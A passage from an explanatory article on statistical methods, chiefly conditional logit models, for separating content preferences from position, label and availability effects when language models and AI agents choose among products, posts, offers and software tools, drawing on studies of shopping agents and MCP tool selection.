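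*Random shuffling* is the easiest design to run and works for menus of any size, but it balances positions only approximately. With 500 random pages of eight staplers, a given stapler will stand first about 62 times on average, but any count from 48 to 77 would be unsurprising. Position terms correct for this imbalance if the researcher has recorded the orders. With ten random trials of a pair, the two orders appear equally often only about a quarter of the time, so balancing by design is better for small studies.

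Using *all permutations* also balances which options come before each option, whether immediately or earlier in the list. Two options need 2 orders, four need 24, and ten need more than 3.6 million, so this is practical only when there are few options.

### How researchers treat order in human choices

Most of these methods come from research on people. Williams developed the squares for experiments in which each subject receives several treatments in succession. Cai and colleagues credit Davidson and Beaver (1977) with adding a term for order to the Bradley–Terry model. In choice experiments with people, economists similarly include a constant for the option on the left or at the top. Some American states rotate the names on ballots from one district or precinct to the next, which is a cyclic rotation across voters. Researchers can then compare a candidate's vote share where the name comes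 first with the share elsewhere.

The direction of the effect varies among people too. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) cites a 1987 paper by Krosnick and Alwin for the finding that survey respondents favour the first options in some tasks and the last in others. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites research by Schwarz and colleagues that links the difference to whether people read the list, which favours early options, or hear it, which favours late ones. That explanation has no obvious counterpart in a model that processes text, but the remedy of varying the order applies equally well to models.

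Language models are easier to study than people in one respect, because a model starts each separate call with no memory of the last one. A researcher can therefore show it the same menu in every order and estimate content and position terms for that one model. A voter marks one ballot in one order, so rotating the order across ballots reveals only the average effect across voters. A survey respondent who sees the same question again in reverse order may remember the first answer.

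### Telling "A" from "first"

If the page labels its first stapler "A" and its second "B", the 1.30 in the worked example combines the effect of being listed first with the effect of being labeled "A". Swapping the staplers while leaving the labels in place can't separate the two. *PageRecall* (2026), a study of question answering from documents, had the same problem with four options. Over 50 questions, its system answered A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. It could have preferred the letter D or the last position. *PageRecall* then asked each question several times with the answer texts moved around and took a majority vote. This reduces both effects but doesn't show which one caused the skew toward D.

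To separate the effect of position from the effect of the label, the researcher has to vary the two independently. With two staplers, this takes four prompts. The table uses invented numbers to split the 1.30 into 0.80 for being listed first and 0.50 for the letter "A".

| Red's place | Red's label | Log-odds of picking red | Red's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.50 = 2.20 | 90% |
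| First | B | 0.90 + 0.80 − 0.50 = 1.20 | 77% |
| Second | A | 0.90 − 0.80 + 0.50 = 0.60 | 65% |
| Second | B | 0.90 − 0.80 − 0.50 = −0.40 | 40% |

The first and last rows are the original experiment. The first and third rows have the same label but different places, so the position term is half the difference between them, or 0.80. The first and second rows have the same place but different labels, so the label term is half their difference, or 0.50. With four options, a researcher can combine four rotations of the options with four rotations of the labels. This gives 16 prompts, in which each option appears exactly once in every combination of place and label. However, a list starting with "B" looks odd, and a model may react to that oddness.

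Studies that varied option order and labels separately have reached different results. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, ran five experiments with every combination of order, label and two other features, and found both order and label effects in GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Telling the models that the order and labels were random did not remove either effect. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that changing which letter stood for which verdict had no effect, and that models leaned towards the first option by only 2.1 percentage points. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, reversed the numbers on long lists but kept the options in place. The models still favoured options near the top, which suggests that they were responding to position rather than number.

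Unusual labels don't solve the problem either. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) replaced A, B, C and D with rare symbols that have no natural order, and the models still favoured some symbols over others. How much of the bias comes from the labels and how much from their positions evidently depends on the model and the task, so researchers have to measure it each time.

### Swapping a displayed attribute

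The same crossing works for anything that a researcher can move from one option to another. Song, Park and colleagues (2026) used it in *Source Preference in the Wild* to test whether AI agents favour search results because of the website they come from. Walmart and eBay sell different products with different descriptions, so a model that picks Walmart's listing more often may be responding to the listing's content rather than the website.

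The team first let 12 models search for products, hotels and academic papers, and identified the websites that each model tended to prefer or avoid. It then paired a result from a preferred site with one from an avoided site, choosing results that met exactly the same requirements of the user's request. It masked the websites' names in the text and showed the source only as a web address below each result. Each pair appeared four times, with the true and the swapped addresses and in both orders:

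| Version | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Item 1, preferred site | Item 2, avoided site |
| 2 | Item 2, avoided site | Item 1, preferred site |
| 3 | Item 1, avoided site | Item 2, preferred site |
| 4 | Item 2, preferred site | Item 1, avoided site |

A model that always takes the first result picks the preferred site in versions 1 and 4, and a model that always takes item 1 picks it in versions 1 and 2. Both pick it half the time. The average can differ from 50% only if the model responds to the address itself.

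For shopping, models chose the item with the preferred address between 60% (GPT-5.4 nano) and 82% (Llama 4 Maverick) of the time. The effect was smaller for papers (54% to 61%) and hotels (51% to 62%). Three of the 12 hotel results could have been chance, including one based on only 15 pairs. This is strong evidence that the address alone affects choices, at least for sites that a model already tends to prefer or avoid.

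The percentages are less useful for comparing models because they are averages over both orders. A model with a strong position effect would score closer to 50% than a model without one, even if both responded to the address equally strongly. Ranking the 12 models would require position terms.

### When position decides every choice

Suppose a model sees the red and blue staplers 20 times, ten times in each order, and always picks the one listed first. The log-likelihood is −6.3 with a position term of 1, −1.0 with a term of 3 and −0.001 with a term of 10. It keeps rising as the term grows, so the position term has no finite estimate, a problem called separation.

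The content term becomes unreliable too. If the software stops at a position term of 10, it will report a content term of 0 with a standard error of about 33. This result shows only that any preference between red and blue is too weak to overcome position, not that the model has no preference. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) encountered this problem in a tool-selection experiment, reported in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, and they warn readers not to interpret such estimates for Qwen3.7-Plus as effects.

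Separation can occur even when the model is not perfectly consistent. If red wins all ten trials in first place and six of ten in second, the first rate corresponds to infinite log-odds, so neither the position term nor the content term has a finite estimate.

A common remedy is a *ridge penalty*, which subtracts a multiple of the squared coefficients from the log-likelihood and so keeps the estimates from growing without limit. With the 20 trials above, subtracting half of each squared coefficient gives a position term of 2.1. A penalty one tenth as strong gives 3.9. Both estimates are finite, but they depend largely on the researcher's choice of penalty. The content term is 0 with either penalty, so adding one gives no new information about the preference.

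Penalties work better if separation affects only a few options in a large dataset. Song and colleagues used a weak penalty when they rated hundreds of websites, some of which won or lost every comparison. When they changed its strength or removed it, no site switched between preferred and avoided, though some sites near the borderline moved into or out of neutral. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) is more cautious. If one model's answers beat another's in essentially every comparison that gives the same winner in both orders, it reports the ranking but treats the size of the gap as unreliable.

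If the model always answers the same menu the same way, repeating it can't separate the effect of position from the effect of content, but changing the options can. If the blue stapler gets gradually cheaper, the model will at some point choose it even from second place, and the discount required measures how much first place is worth. GPT-4o's choices between a car and different sums of money contain this kind of information.

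### Repeated calls are not independent evidence

Calls to a model are cheap, so researchers often repeat the same menus many times. Suppose they show a model 50 pairs of staplers 20 times each, and it picks the cheaper stapler in 600 of the 1,000 calls. If all the calls were independent, the 60% would have a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. But if the model gives the same answer every time it is shown a given pair, the 1,000 calls provide only 50 independent observations of how it chooses between staplers in general, and the standard error is 6.9 points.

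Most cases fall in between. If *m* is the number of calls per pair and *r* is the correlation between answers about the same pair, the effective sample size is the total number of calls divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With 20 calls per pair and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 10.5, so 1,000 calls give an effective sample size of about 95. Repeated calls still help measure the model's probabilities on those 50 pairs, but they add little information about other staplers.

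*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls the mistake *pseudoreplication*. Reversing the order of a pair does not create a new observation either, so *What Proves You Wrong* counts both orders as one case. Counting them separately would double the apparent sample.

The usual solution is to calculate uncertainty from whole groups of related calls. Song and colleagues had 86,362 shopping comparisons for GPT-5.4 nano, but these came from only 1,373 user requests. They therefore drew requests at random, with replacement, kept all the comparisons from each one, and refitted their statistical model. They did this 10,000 times and used the spread of the results to measure uncertainty.

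Liu and colleagues tested confidence intervals in simulations where they knew the true values. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 83–84% of the time when the calculation treated verdicts on the same prompt as independent, and 94–95% of the time when it grouped verdicts by prompt. Grouping did not fix the intervals from a model that left out position and the other biases. Those intervals contained the true value 55% of the time in the smallest samples and only 36% in the largest, because more data narrowed them around the wrong number.

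## Separating preference from availability

Availability varies in real records because shops run out of stock and search engines return some products far more often than others. The conditional logit accounts for this by modelling each choice given the options that were available.

### An example with unequal menus

Suppose a model chooses among three products with true values of 3 for X, 1 for Y and 1 for Z. A value here is the exponential of systematic utility, so the model picks X over either of the others at odds of 3 to 1 and is indifferent between Y and Z. It sees 80 menus that offer Y and Z, and 20 that offer X and Z. On average, it picks Y and Z 40 times each from the first set of menus, and picks X 15 times and Z 5 times from the second.

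| Product | Menus containing it | Expected picks | Picks per offer | Logit estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 15 | 75% | 3 |
| Y | 80 | 40 | 50% | 1 |
| Z | 100 | 45 | 45% | 1 |

The raw counts rank X last because X appeared on few menus. Dividing by the number of offers correctly puts X first, but it also puts Y above Z. Z's rate is lower only because X was also on offer in 20 of Z's trials and in none of Y's.

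The logit compares each product only with the others on the same menu. Y and Z were picked equally often when offered together, so their values are equal. X beat Z by 15 to 5, so its value is three times Z's. With more complicated menus, the fit chooses values that make each option's expected number of picks equal its actual number, as Qu, Galichon and colleagues (2023) show in *On Sinkhorn's Algorithm and Choice Modeling*. Here, Z's expected number is 80 × 1/(1 + 1) + 20 × 1/(3 + 1) = 45, which matches the table.

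The mix of menus doesn't bias the estimated utilities because the probability of a trial is the probability of the menu times the probability of the pick given that menu. The logarithm of this product is a sum, and normally only the term for the pick contains the utilities. If the researcher had shown the Y and Z menu 800 times instead of 80, the expected counts would be very different, but the logit would still recover 3, 1 and 1.

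Even with conditioning on the menu, the estimate of X's value relative to Z is imprecise because only 20 trials include X. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 8.2.

### Menus have to be linked

X and Y never appear on the same menu. The logit can still compare them because both appear with Z, which it assumes is worth the same alongside either one. If the 20 menus had instead offered X and a fourth product, W, the logit could not compare X with Y, because values of X and W ten times as large would fit the data equally well.

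A link also needs wins in both directions. If X had beaten Z in all 20 trials, the result would be separation. According to Qu and colleagues, the full condition is that however the researcher divides the options into two groups, each group must contain an option that the model picked at least once over one from the other group.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) shows that rankings can be wrong when few comparisons link the options. It examines Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers and a Bradley–Terry model ranks the results. The voters are human, but the estimation problem is the same as with AI choosers. The site regularly retires models, so newer ones are never compared with them. In a simulation of 2,000 contests among seven models of known skill, the rankings were correct when any two models could be paired, but four of the seven were misplaced when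 the pairings were restricted.

In a second simulation, one of four models was retired halfway through, just as the mix of tasks changed. This changed the ranking, because the retired model's results came mostly from the old tasks. Combining menus from different prompts or model versions could change a ranking in the same way, since an option that appears in both sets may not have the same value in each.

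### The record of what was on offer

The logit method depends on an accurate record of which options were available for each pick. If the researcher has only the 100 picks and assumes that X, Y and Z were always available, the logit estimates are proportional to the raw counts of 15, 40 and 45, and X is last again.

For a language model, that record is easy to keep because the options are in the prompt, though it is harder to establish whether the model made use of every one. Ecologists who study where animals live and feed have never had the options listed for them, and they have worked on the problem for decades.

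Ecologists compare how much an animal uses a habitat with how much of it is available. If an animal spends 60% of its time in woodland that covers 30% of the area, it uses woodland twice as much as its availability would suggest. But it can be hard to decide what counts as available. If the animal spends its other 40% in meadow, which covers 20% of the area, and the rest is a lake it never enters, woodland and meadow both have a use-to-availability ratio of 2 and look preferred. If the lake is excluded, woodland makes up 60% of the remaining area and meadow 40%, so both ratios fall to 1 and the animal seems to have no preference. In both cases, the animal shows no preference between woodland and meadow.

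In *The comparison of usage and availability measurements for evaluating resource preference*, Johnson (1980) proposed ranking habitats by use and by availability, then comparing each habitat's two ranks. This method gives comparable results whether or not a doubtful habitat is included. Johnson also arranged selection processes in a hierarchy. For example, an animal may first settle in a home range and then choose habitats within it. The preferences measured can differ between levels.

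Availability can also change from one observation to the next. Sea ice moves, so a polar bear has different habitats available in spring than in late summer. *Assessing Habitat Selection When Availability Changes* (Arthur and colleagues, 1996) used maximum likelihood to estimate how often an animal would use each habitat if all were equally available, and applied the method to female polar bears carrying satellite transmitters in the Bering and Chukchi Seas. *The application of discrete choice models to wildlife resource selection studies* (Cooper and Millspaugh, 1999) adopted discrete-choice models from economics and tested them on where elk bed down during the day.

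Researchers in such studies still have to guess, in part, which options were available. *Northern Bobwhite roost site selection influences survival during the non-breeding season* compares each roost that a quail used with 20 random places within 180 metres, the average distance between successive roosts. A different radius would change the set of available places and could change the estimated preferences.

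Ecologists have also found that correctly identifying the available options may not be enough to isolate preference. *Weather Conditions Drive Dynamic Habitat Selection in a Generalist Predator* reports that owls used their two main types of land cover more evenly than changes in availability would predict. The strength of their preference apparently depended on how much of each type was available, which a logit model with fixed utilities can't represent.

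### Ten posts out of a hundred

In a study published in November 2026, Pagan and colleagues applied these ideas to language models on a large scale. They used 10,000 Twitter/X posts by 1,000 people whose age, gender, ideology and six other characteristics were known from a YouGov survey. They sorted the posts by date, divided them into 100 pools of 100, and shuffled each pool. GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose ten posts from every pool. The models repeated the task for each combination of six instructions, such as to find posts that would go viral or start a debate, and five levels of information about the author and the post, for a total of 9,000 trials.

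When the models saw only the text and were told simply to rank the posts, news and social issues were 27.6 percentage points more common among the picks than among the posts passed over. *Polarization by Default* (2026), an earlier audit by the same group, instead subtracted a topic's share of the pool from its share of the picks, as ecologists do when they compare use with availability. Since the picks are a tenth of each pool, that measure would give 0.9 × 27.6, or about 25 points. News and social issues made up 35% of all the posts, and therefore about 60% of the picks.

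A gap of this kind does not show what the models responded to. News accounted for 49% of the posts by authors aged 65 and over but only 15% of those by authors under 25, so a model that favours news will also appear to favour older authors. To separate a preference for news from a preference for older authors, Pagan and colleagues fitted a conditional logit that compares posts only within the same pool. Each post appears in just one pool, so the pools are linked only by shared features. The fit assumes that an extra unit of length, for example, counts equally in every pool.

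The first fit used only the author characteristics, and the second added the content of the posts, such as topic, length and sentiment. Counting each model separately, 78 demographic effects were statistically significant in the first fit. In the second, the median of these effects shrank by 32.8%, 25 were no longer significant and three changed direction. Claude's coefficient for male authors fell from 0.10 to 0.04, so the odds in favour of a man's post went from about 11% higher to 4% higher.

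The models had no information about the authors in these trials, so any remaining effect must come from unmeasured features of the text or from chance. The true contribution of content is probably somewhat larger than the measured 32.8%. Adding content features also reduces the unexplained noise, which raises the scale of all the coefficients, including the demographic ones.

The counts of significant effects are less reliable than the median. Conditioning on a pool removes differences between pools, but six rankings of the same 100 posts are still not independent observations. Pagan and colleagues present conditioning as an alternative to standard errors that allow for this grouping. Their finding that all three models favour Asian authors, for instance, is significant in every fit but rests on only 17 people.

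### Several picks from one menu

The formula for a single pick has to change when the model chooses ten posts at once. Pagan and colleagues multiply the values of the posts in the chosen set, then divide by the sum of the same product over every possible set of ten. There are about 17 trillion such sets, but the software doesn't have to list them. The sum for sets of *k* posts among the first *n* equals the sum for sets of *k* among the first *n* − 1, plus the value of post *n* times the sum for sets of *k* − 1 among the first *n* − 1. Repeating this step about 1,000 times gives the sum for all sets of ten.

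If a model picks two of three options, X, Y and Z, with weights 3, 1 and 1, and the probability of each pair is proportional to the product of its weights, the products are 3 for X and Y, 3 for X and Z, and 1 for Y and Z. X is therefore in the chosen pair with probability 6/7, or 86%. If the model instead makes one pick, removes it from the menu and picks again, X is left out only when Y and Z are both picked. This has a probability of 2 × 1/5 × 1/4, or 10%, so X is chosen 90% of the time.

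The choice of formula therefore affects the estimates. If the model picks one at a time and the researcher uses the formula for sets, X's estimated value will be 4.5 instead of 3. The error is smaller when the model picks only a small share of the menu. If it picks ten of 100 posts, and nearly all the posts are equally attractive, a post with a true value of 3 would have an estimated value of about 3.3.

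*Discrete-Choice Modeling in Wildlife Studies* (McDonald, Manly and colleagues, 2006) gives separate methods for choosers that can pick the same thing again, for successive picks in a known order, and for picks whose order is unknown. An owl can return to the same tree, whereas a ranked list shouldn't repeat a post. The models in the 100-post study had to list their ten picks from most to least relevant, but the fit uses only which posts each model chose, not their order. Using the order would turn each answer into ten successive choices, the first from 100 posts, the second from 99, and so on. This would extract more information, but it assumes that earlier picks affect later ones only by removing posts from the options. A model that avoids near-duplicates or tries to cover several topics would violate the assumptions of both the ordered and unordered formulas.

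### When a search engine writes the menu

In the X, Y and Z example, it did not matter why some menus were more common than others, but it does matter when the reason for including an option also affects the model's pick and the researcher has no record of that reason.

Suppose a model chooses between a cheap stapler and an expensive one. Being expensive lowers a stapler's log-odds of being chosen by 1, and suiting the customer's request raises them by 2. Half of each kind suit the request, but the researcher records only the price. If the shop pairs the staplers at random, the model picks the expensive one 33% of the time. If a search engine instead shows expensive staplers only when they suit the request, the model picks the expensive one 73% of the time when the cheap one is unsuitable and 27% of the time when it is suitable, which averages 50%. The logit's estimated price effect would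 then be zero, even with a complete record of the staplers shown.

A researcher can avoid this by drawing the shortlists at random. Including the search engine's relevance score as a feature also works, to the extent that the score captures what makes a product suitable. Even a correct estimate describes only the model's choice among products that reach the shortlist. If a search engine shows a product to 10% of customers and the model then buys it half the time, the product gets 5% of sales, and the seller may gain more from a better search ranking than from a lower price. Johnson's hierarchy makes the same distinction for animals.

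Agents can also shape the set of options they choose from. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulates a market in which AI agents acting for customers search for restaurants or contractors, message them, receive offers and pay. In the more realistic version, the agent writes its own search query. When the researchers raised the number of search results from 3 to as many as 100, most models still contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, although Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them. An agent can pay only a business that has sent it an offer, so the options for its final choice are the offers it received, not all the businesses in the search results.

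### First offers

The same simulation tested the order of search results separately from the order in which offers arrived. When three identical businesses appeared in different positions in the search results, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often, but the small open model Qwen3-4B chose the third position 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors. Arrival order had a much larger effect. Depending on the model and the market, agents accepted the first offer 60–100% of the time and almost never accepted the third.

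Bansal and colleagues describe a 10- to 30-fold advantage for businesses that respond first, but in their mildest case the ratio was 4.5. GPT-4.1 accepted the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third contractor's 13.3% of the time. Every model they tested still strongly favoured the first offer.

This result is easy to misread as a position effect. The researchers report that agents often paid without waiting for another offer, so they were choosing between accepting the first offer and waiting. If an analyst treats all three offers as a single menu, the logit estimate of the first offer's position term will be very large, or infinite if the agent always accepted that offer, even though the agent had not seen the other two. In records from a real market, the same mistake would make the businesses that reply fastest look like the ones the model prefers.

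A better analysis treats each moment as a separate choice between accepting one of the offers received so far and waiting for more. Only the trials in which the agent held at least two offers can show a preference between them, and these trials are not a random sample, since an agent is more likely to wait if the first offer is poor. A simpler design holds back all the offers until the last has arrived, then shows them together in random order.

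*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) screens models for a first-offer effect before estimating their preferences. It shows models two or three hotels at once and measures how often they book whichever came earlier in the list. Five of 28 models did so at least 88% of the time, and Kireyev excludes them from the preference estimates. This screens for the effect of list order, but a model can be almost unaffected by list order and still usually take the first offer to arrive, as GPT-4.1 did in the simulated market. Testing for an effect of arrival order requires offers that arrive one at a time.

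## Position effects when AI agents choose products and tools

Researchers can separate the effect of an option's position in a list from the effect of the order in which offers arrive by showing an agent all its options before it chooses and shuffling them. They have run such experiments with shopping agents and with agents that choose software tools.

### Eight products on a page

Allouah and colleagues built a mock shop called ACES (Agentic e-Commerce Simulator), which displays eight products per page in two rows of four. They stocked it with eight types of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, using eight real Amazon listings for each type. On every page of the main experiment, the software shuffled the products and randomly changed their prices, star ratings and review counts. It also gave a "Sponsored" badge to between one and four products, an "Overall Pick" badge to one of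 the others, and a low-stock warning to one more. The software assigned positions and badges at random, so neither could reflect a product's quality.

The systematic utility of a product was

*V* = row + column + badges + *b*₁ × ln(price) + *b*₂ × rating + *b*₃ × ln(reviews) + *θ*

where *θ* is a constant for each product that captures whatever its brand, title and picture contribute. The bottom row and the fourth column have terms of zero. This leaves four position terms to estimate instead of seven, on the assumption that the top row is worth the same in every column. The team fitted the model separately for three AI models, using between 3,756 and 3,953 pages each.

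| Coefficient | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1.224 | 1.045 | 0.344 |
| Column 1 | −0.297 | 1.122 | −0.264 |
| Column 2 | 0.557 | 0.019 | −0.742 |
| Column 3 | 0.416 | −0.013 | 0.162 |
| Rating, per star | 4.913 | 8.300 | 5.388 |
| ln(price) | −1.623 | −1.612 | −2.190 |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 1.060 | 0.802 | 1.897 |
| "Sponsored" badge | −0.135 | −0.248 | −0.263 |

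The position terms have standard errors of 0.04 to 0.07, so the larger ones are well beyond chance. On a page of eight identical products, everything except position cancels, so these terms alone determine each product's chance of being chosen. For Claude, the bottom right place has a value of exp(0) = 1, and the second place in the top row has a value of exp(1.224 + 0.557) = 5.94. The eight values add up to 22.02, so Claude has a 1/22.02 = 4.5% chance of choosing the product at the bottom right and a 5.94/22.02 = 27% chance of choosing the one in the second place of the top row. The same calculation gives the other shares in the table.

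| Model | Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top | 11.5% | 27.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| | Bottom | 3.4% | 7.9% | 6.9% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top | 37.4% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 12.2% |
| | Bottom | 13.1% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top | 13.1% | 8.1% | 20.1% | 17.1% |
| | Bottom | 9.3% | 5.8% | 14.3% | 12.1% |

All three models favour the top row, but no single position is best for all of them. GPT-4.1 favours the top left corner, where a reader of English would start, by a wide margin. With Claude, that corner gives a product less than half the advantage of the position next to it. A seller who pays for the top left corner would therefore do well with GPT-4.1 but rather badly with Claude.

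Dividing the top-row coefficient by the rating coefficient makes the three models comparable. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top has the same effect on Claude's choices as adding 0.25 stars to its rating. The equivalent is 0.13 stars for GPT-4.1 and 0.06 for Gemini. Claude and GPT-4.1 have similar top-row coefficients, but the effect relative to ratings is about twice as large for Claude.

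The shares for identical products are predictions, since the main experiment had no pages of identical products. A separate test showed eight listings that were the same except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. GPT-4.1 chose that listing 85% of the time, whereas the fitted coefficients predict only 23% on average over the eight places, and 58% even if the better listing always stood at the top left. Claude chose the better listing 71% of the time, against a prediction of at most 38%. A small advantage evidently affects choices far more when the products are otherwise identical. The coefficients summarise choices among varied products, so they probably overstate how much position would matter on a page where only one detail differs.

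### The same products as plain text

The agents in the main experiment saw a screenshot, so their image processing could have caused the position effects. To check, Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same products in a numbered text list without pictures, written in a structured format that software uses to exchange data.

Claude's position coefficients fall almost steadily from 2.010 for first place to 0.252 for seventh and zero for eighth. Given eight identical products, it would choose the first 30% of the time and the last 4%. GPT-4.1 also favours first place, with a coefficient of 1.078, but its other coefficients are small and follow no clear pattern. It would choose the first of eight identical products 27% of the time and the last 9%. Gemini most favours third place (0.677), although the team ran only a fifth as many trials with it, and most of its other position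 coefficients could be due to chance.

Image processing is therefore not the main cause. Allouah and colleagues conclude that the biases "remain intact" in text, but they shrank by about half relative to ratings. The gap between Claude's best and worst positions was worth 0.42 stars on the page and 0.21 in the list. For GPT-4.1, the gap fell from 0.26 stars to 0.11. The raw position coefficients don't show this decline for Claude because its rating coefficient nearly doubled, from 4.913 to 9.701, while the gap between its highest and lowest position coefficients stayed at about 2.

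Badges also had more influence in the text list than on the page. An "Overall Pick" badge would raise a product's chance of being chosen by Claude from 10% to 24% on the page and to 58% in the list. With GPT-4.1, a "Sponsored" badge would lower a 10% chance to 8.0% on the page and to 1.8% in the list. This is possibly because the list states whether each product has each badge, whereas the badge on a screenshot is small text that a model can overlook.

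Claude's choices were concentrated. It saw 64 products, but the text fit includes only 49, presumably because it never chose the other 15. A product that is never chosen has no finite constant, and leaving it out doesn't distort the position terms because the fit would give it a choice probability of zero anyway.

### Telling the agent to ignore position

In September 2025 the team tried an obvious remedy by instructing the agent to ignore position and evaluate products only on their description, price, ratings, reviews and perhaps badges. In a further version, they also told the agent that the user was price sensitive.

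| Coefficient | Model | Default prompt | Told to ignore position | Also told the user is price sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row of the page | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.250 | 1.039 | 0.602 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 1.076 | 0.977 | 0.616 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.659 | 0.420 | −0.206 |
| First place in the text list | Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.010 | 1.947 | 1.150 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 1.078 | 0.743 | 0.044 |

The instruction to ignore position had a modest effect. Allouah and colleagues report no statistically significant change in the effects of page position for Claude or GPT-4.1. That is right for GPT-4.1, but Claude's top-row coefficient fell by 0.21, more than three standard errors of the difference. Its rating coefficient also rose, from 4.886 to 5.788, so the top row lost about 30% of its value relative to ratings.

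Adding one sentence about the user's budget had a much larger effect, reducing Claude's top-row coefficient from 1.039 to 0.602 and almost eliminating GPT-4.1's preference for first place in the text list. The price coefficients on the page became three to five times as large. Choices also became more predictable, so the smaller position terms can't be due to extra noise. Position mattered less when the agent had a clear criterion. Most of the measured effect may therefore come from the deliberately vague default prompt, and shoppers who say what they want would be less affected by position.

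### The effect can change with an update

Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash during the study. In a test that varied only the order of the products, a product's odds of being chosen were 7% lower in the top row than in the bottom row with the Preview version (coefficient −0.071) and 80% higher with its successor (0.586). The team calls this an inversion, but the old preference for the bottom row was so slight that the change is better described as a new bias. Market shares also shifted, and one Fitbit watch lost 25 percentage points without any change to its listing.

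A model's position bias can also change while its name stays the same. Allouah and colleagues ran the main experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash in early August 2025 and again in late September, and the model's top-row coefficient rose from 0.344 to 0.659, a much larger change than chance would produce. Estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 stayed almost the same over that period. In a later poster that features Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, the team again reports that position effects differ across models but gives no coefficients.

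### Choosing between software tools

The order in which an agent sees its options matters more for software tools than for products on a shop page, because products differ in many ways while tools often do exactly the same job. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets independent developers offer tools to any AI application. The model receives only the name of the server that hosts a tool and the tool's own name, description, and parameters (the inputs it accepts), so it cannot see how the tool works. Among 367,174 MCP tools, Li and colleagues found 169 email tools that shared a name but had 78 different sets of parameters between them.

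In August and September 2026, they tested which of these four fields affects a model's choice. They used five tasks, such as sending an email or placing an order, and wrote 50 requests for each. Every request came with two, three or five tools that could all do the job and that differed in one field, apart from a random two-letter suffix in the name. The researchers rotated the tools so that each stood in each place equally often, and counted the tool that the model called as its pick. No tool ever ran. The equation is the conditional logit with a term for the field and a term for each place:

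*P*(*i*) = exp(*βx*ᵢ + *γ*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*βx*ⱼ + *γ*ⱼ)

For names and parameters, *x* is 1 if the tool has the more common version of the field and 0 if it has the rarer one. For descriptions, *x* is 1 if the text explains the parameters and 0 if it only states what the tool does. The coefficient *β* measures the preference for the version coded 1, and *γ* measures the advantage of a given position over the last position. The other three fields are the same for every tool on the menu, so they cancel.

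The table summarises the results for menus of three tools, with one estimate for each model and task. (One task has two versions of its requests, so there are 30 combinations, minus a few with no finite estimate.)

| Field | Example of the two versions | Estimates clearly different from zero | Median size of those estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server name | "order-server" or "shop-server" | 19 of 29 | 1.48 |
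| Tool name | "place_order" or "create_order" | 6 of 29 | 0.84 |
| Description | Explains the parameters or doesn't | 21 of 30 | 1.72 |
| Parameters | Separate inputs or one combined input | 23 of 28 | 3.82 |

A coefficient of 3.82 means odds of about 46 to 1 between tools that do the same thing. Models usually preferred a tool with separate inputs, such as customer, item and quantity, to one that wraps them all in a single object. Input names also affected their choices. When the researchers renamed an email tool's "to" field "recipient_id", models chose the renamed version over the original only 1–10% of the time. When they renamed it "receiver" instead, the share was 35–51%. Li and colleagues suggest that "recipient_id" reads like a request for an identification number instead of an email address. The penalty almost disappeared when they gave both fields the same explanatory text, which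 supports this explanation.

Position decided most choices between tools that differed only in name. With two tools for placing an order, all five models picked the first-listed tool in 92–100% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also picked the first tool every time when only the descriptions differed, and Qwen3.7-Plus did so whichever field differed. When a model always picks the first tool, the data can't show whether it prefers one tool over the other, a case of separation. With three tools for reporting software problems that differed only in their own names, four of the five models picked the first one in 79–96% of trials, where chance would give 33%.

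A large enough difference between the tools could outweigh their order. When one order-placing tool had separate inputs and the other a combined one, GPT-5.4 mini picked the tool with separate inputs 97% of the time and the first-listed tool only 51% of the time. Claude picked the tool with separate inputs 76% of the time. Since that tool was listed first in half the trials, Claude must have picked it in at least 52% of the trials where it was listed second. When only the names or descriptions differed, Claude never picked the second-listed tool.

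Li and colleagues also tested pairs of email tools that differed in all four fields at once. They used every combination of the fields in both orders, which gave 32 versions of each request. This variation in content let them estimate the position effect precisely for four of the models. Being listed first added between 0.71 and 2.46 to a tool's log-odds of being chosen, less than having the preferred parameters did for each of these models. An increase of 0.71 would give the first of two equally good tools 67% of the choices. Yet when two email tools differed only in whether they had an optional field for copying in another recipient, every model picked the first one at least 81% of the time. Position therefore had a larger effect on at least one model when the tools were nearly identical, which a single fixed position term can't represent.

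Preferences for content also depended on the set of options. When one of three email tools had a fuller description, Gemini 3.5 Flash favoured that tool (coefficient 3.50). When two of the three had it, Gemini favoured the tool with the brief description (−1.83). The overall estimate of 0.55 combines these opposite preferences, so readers can't infer either from it.

### A request that only one tool can meet

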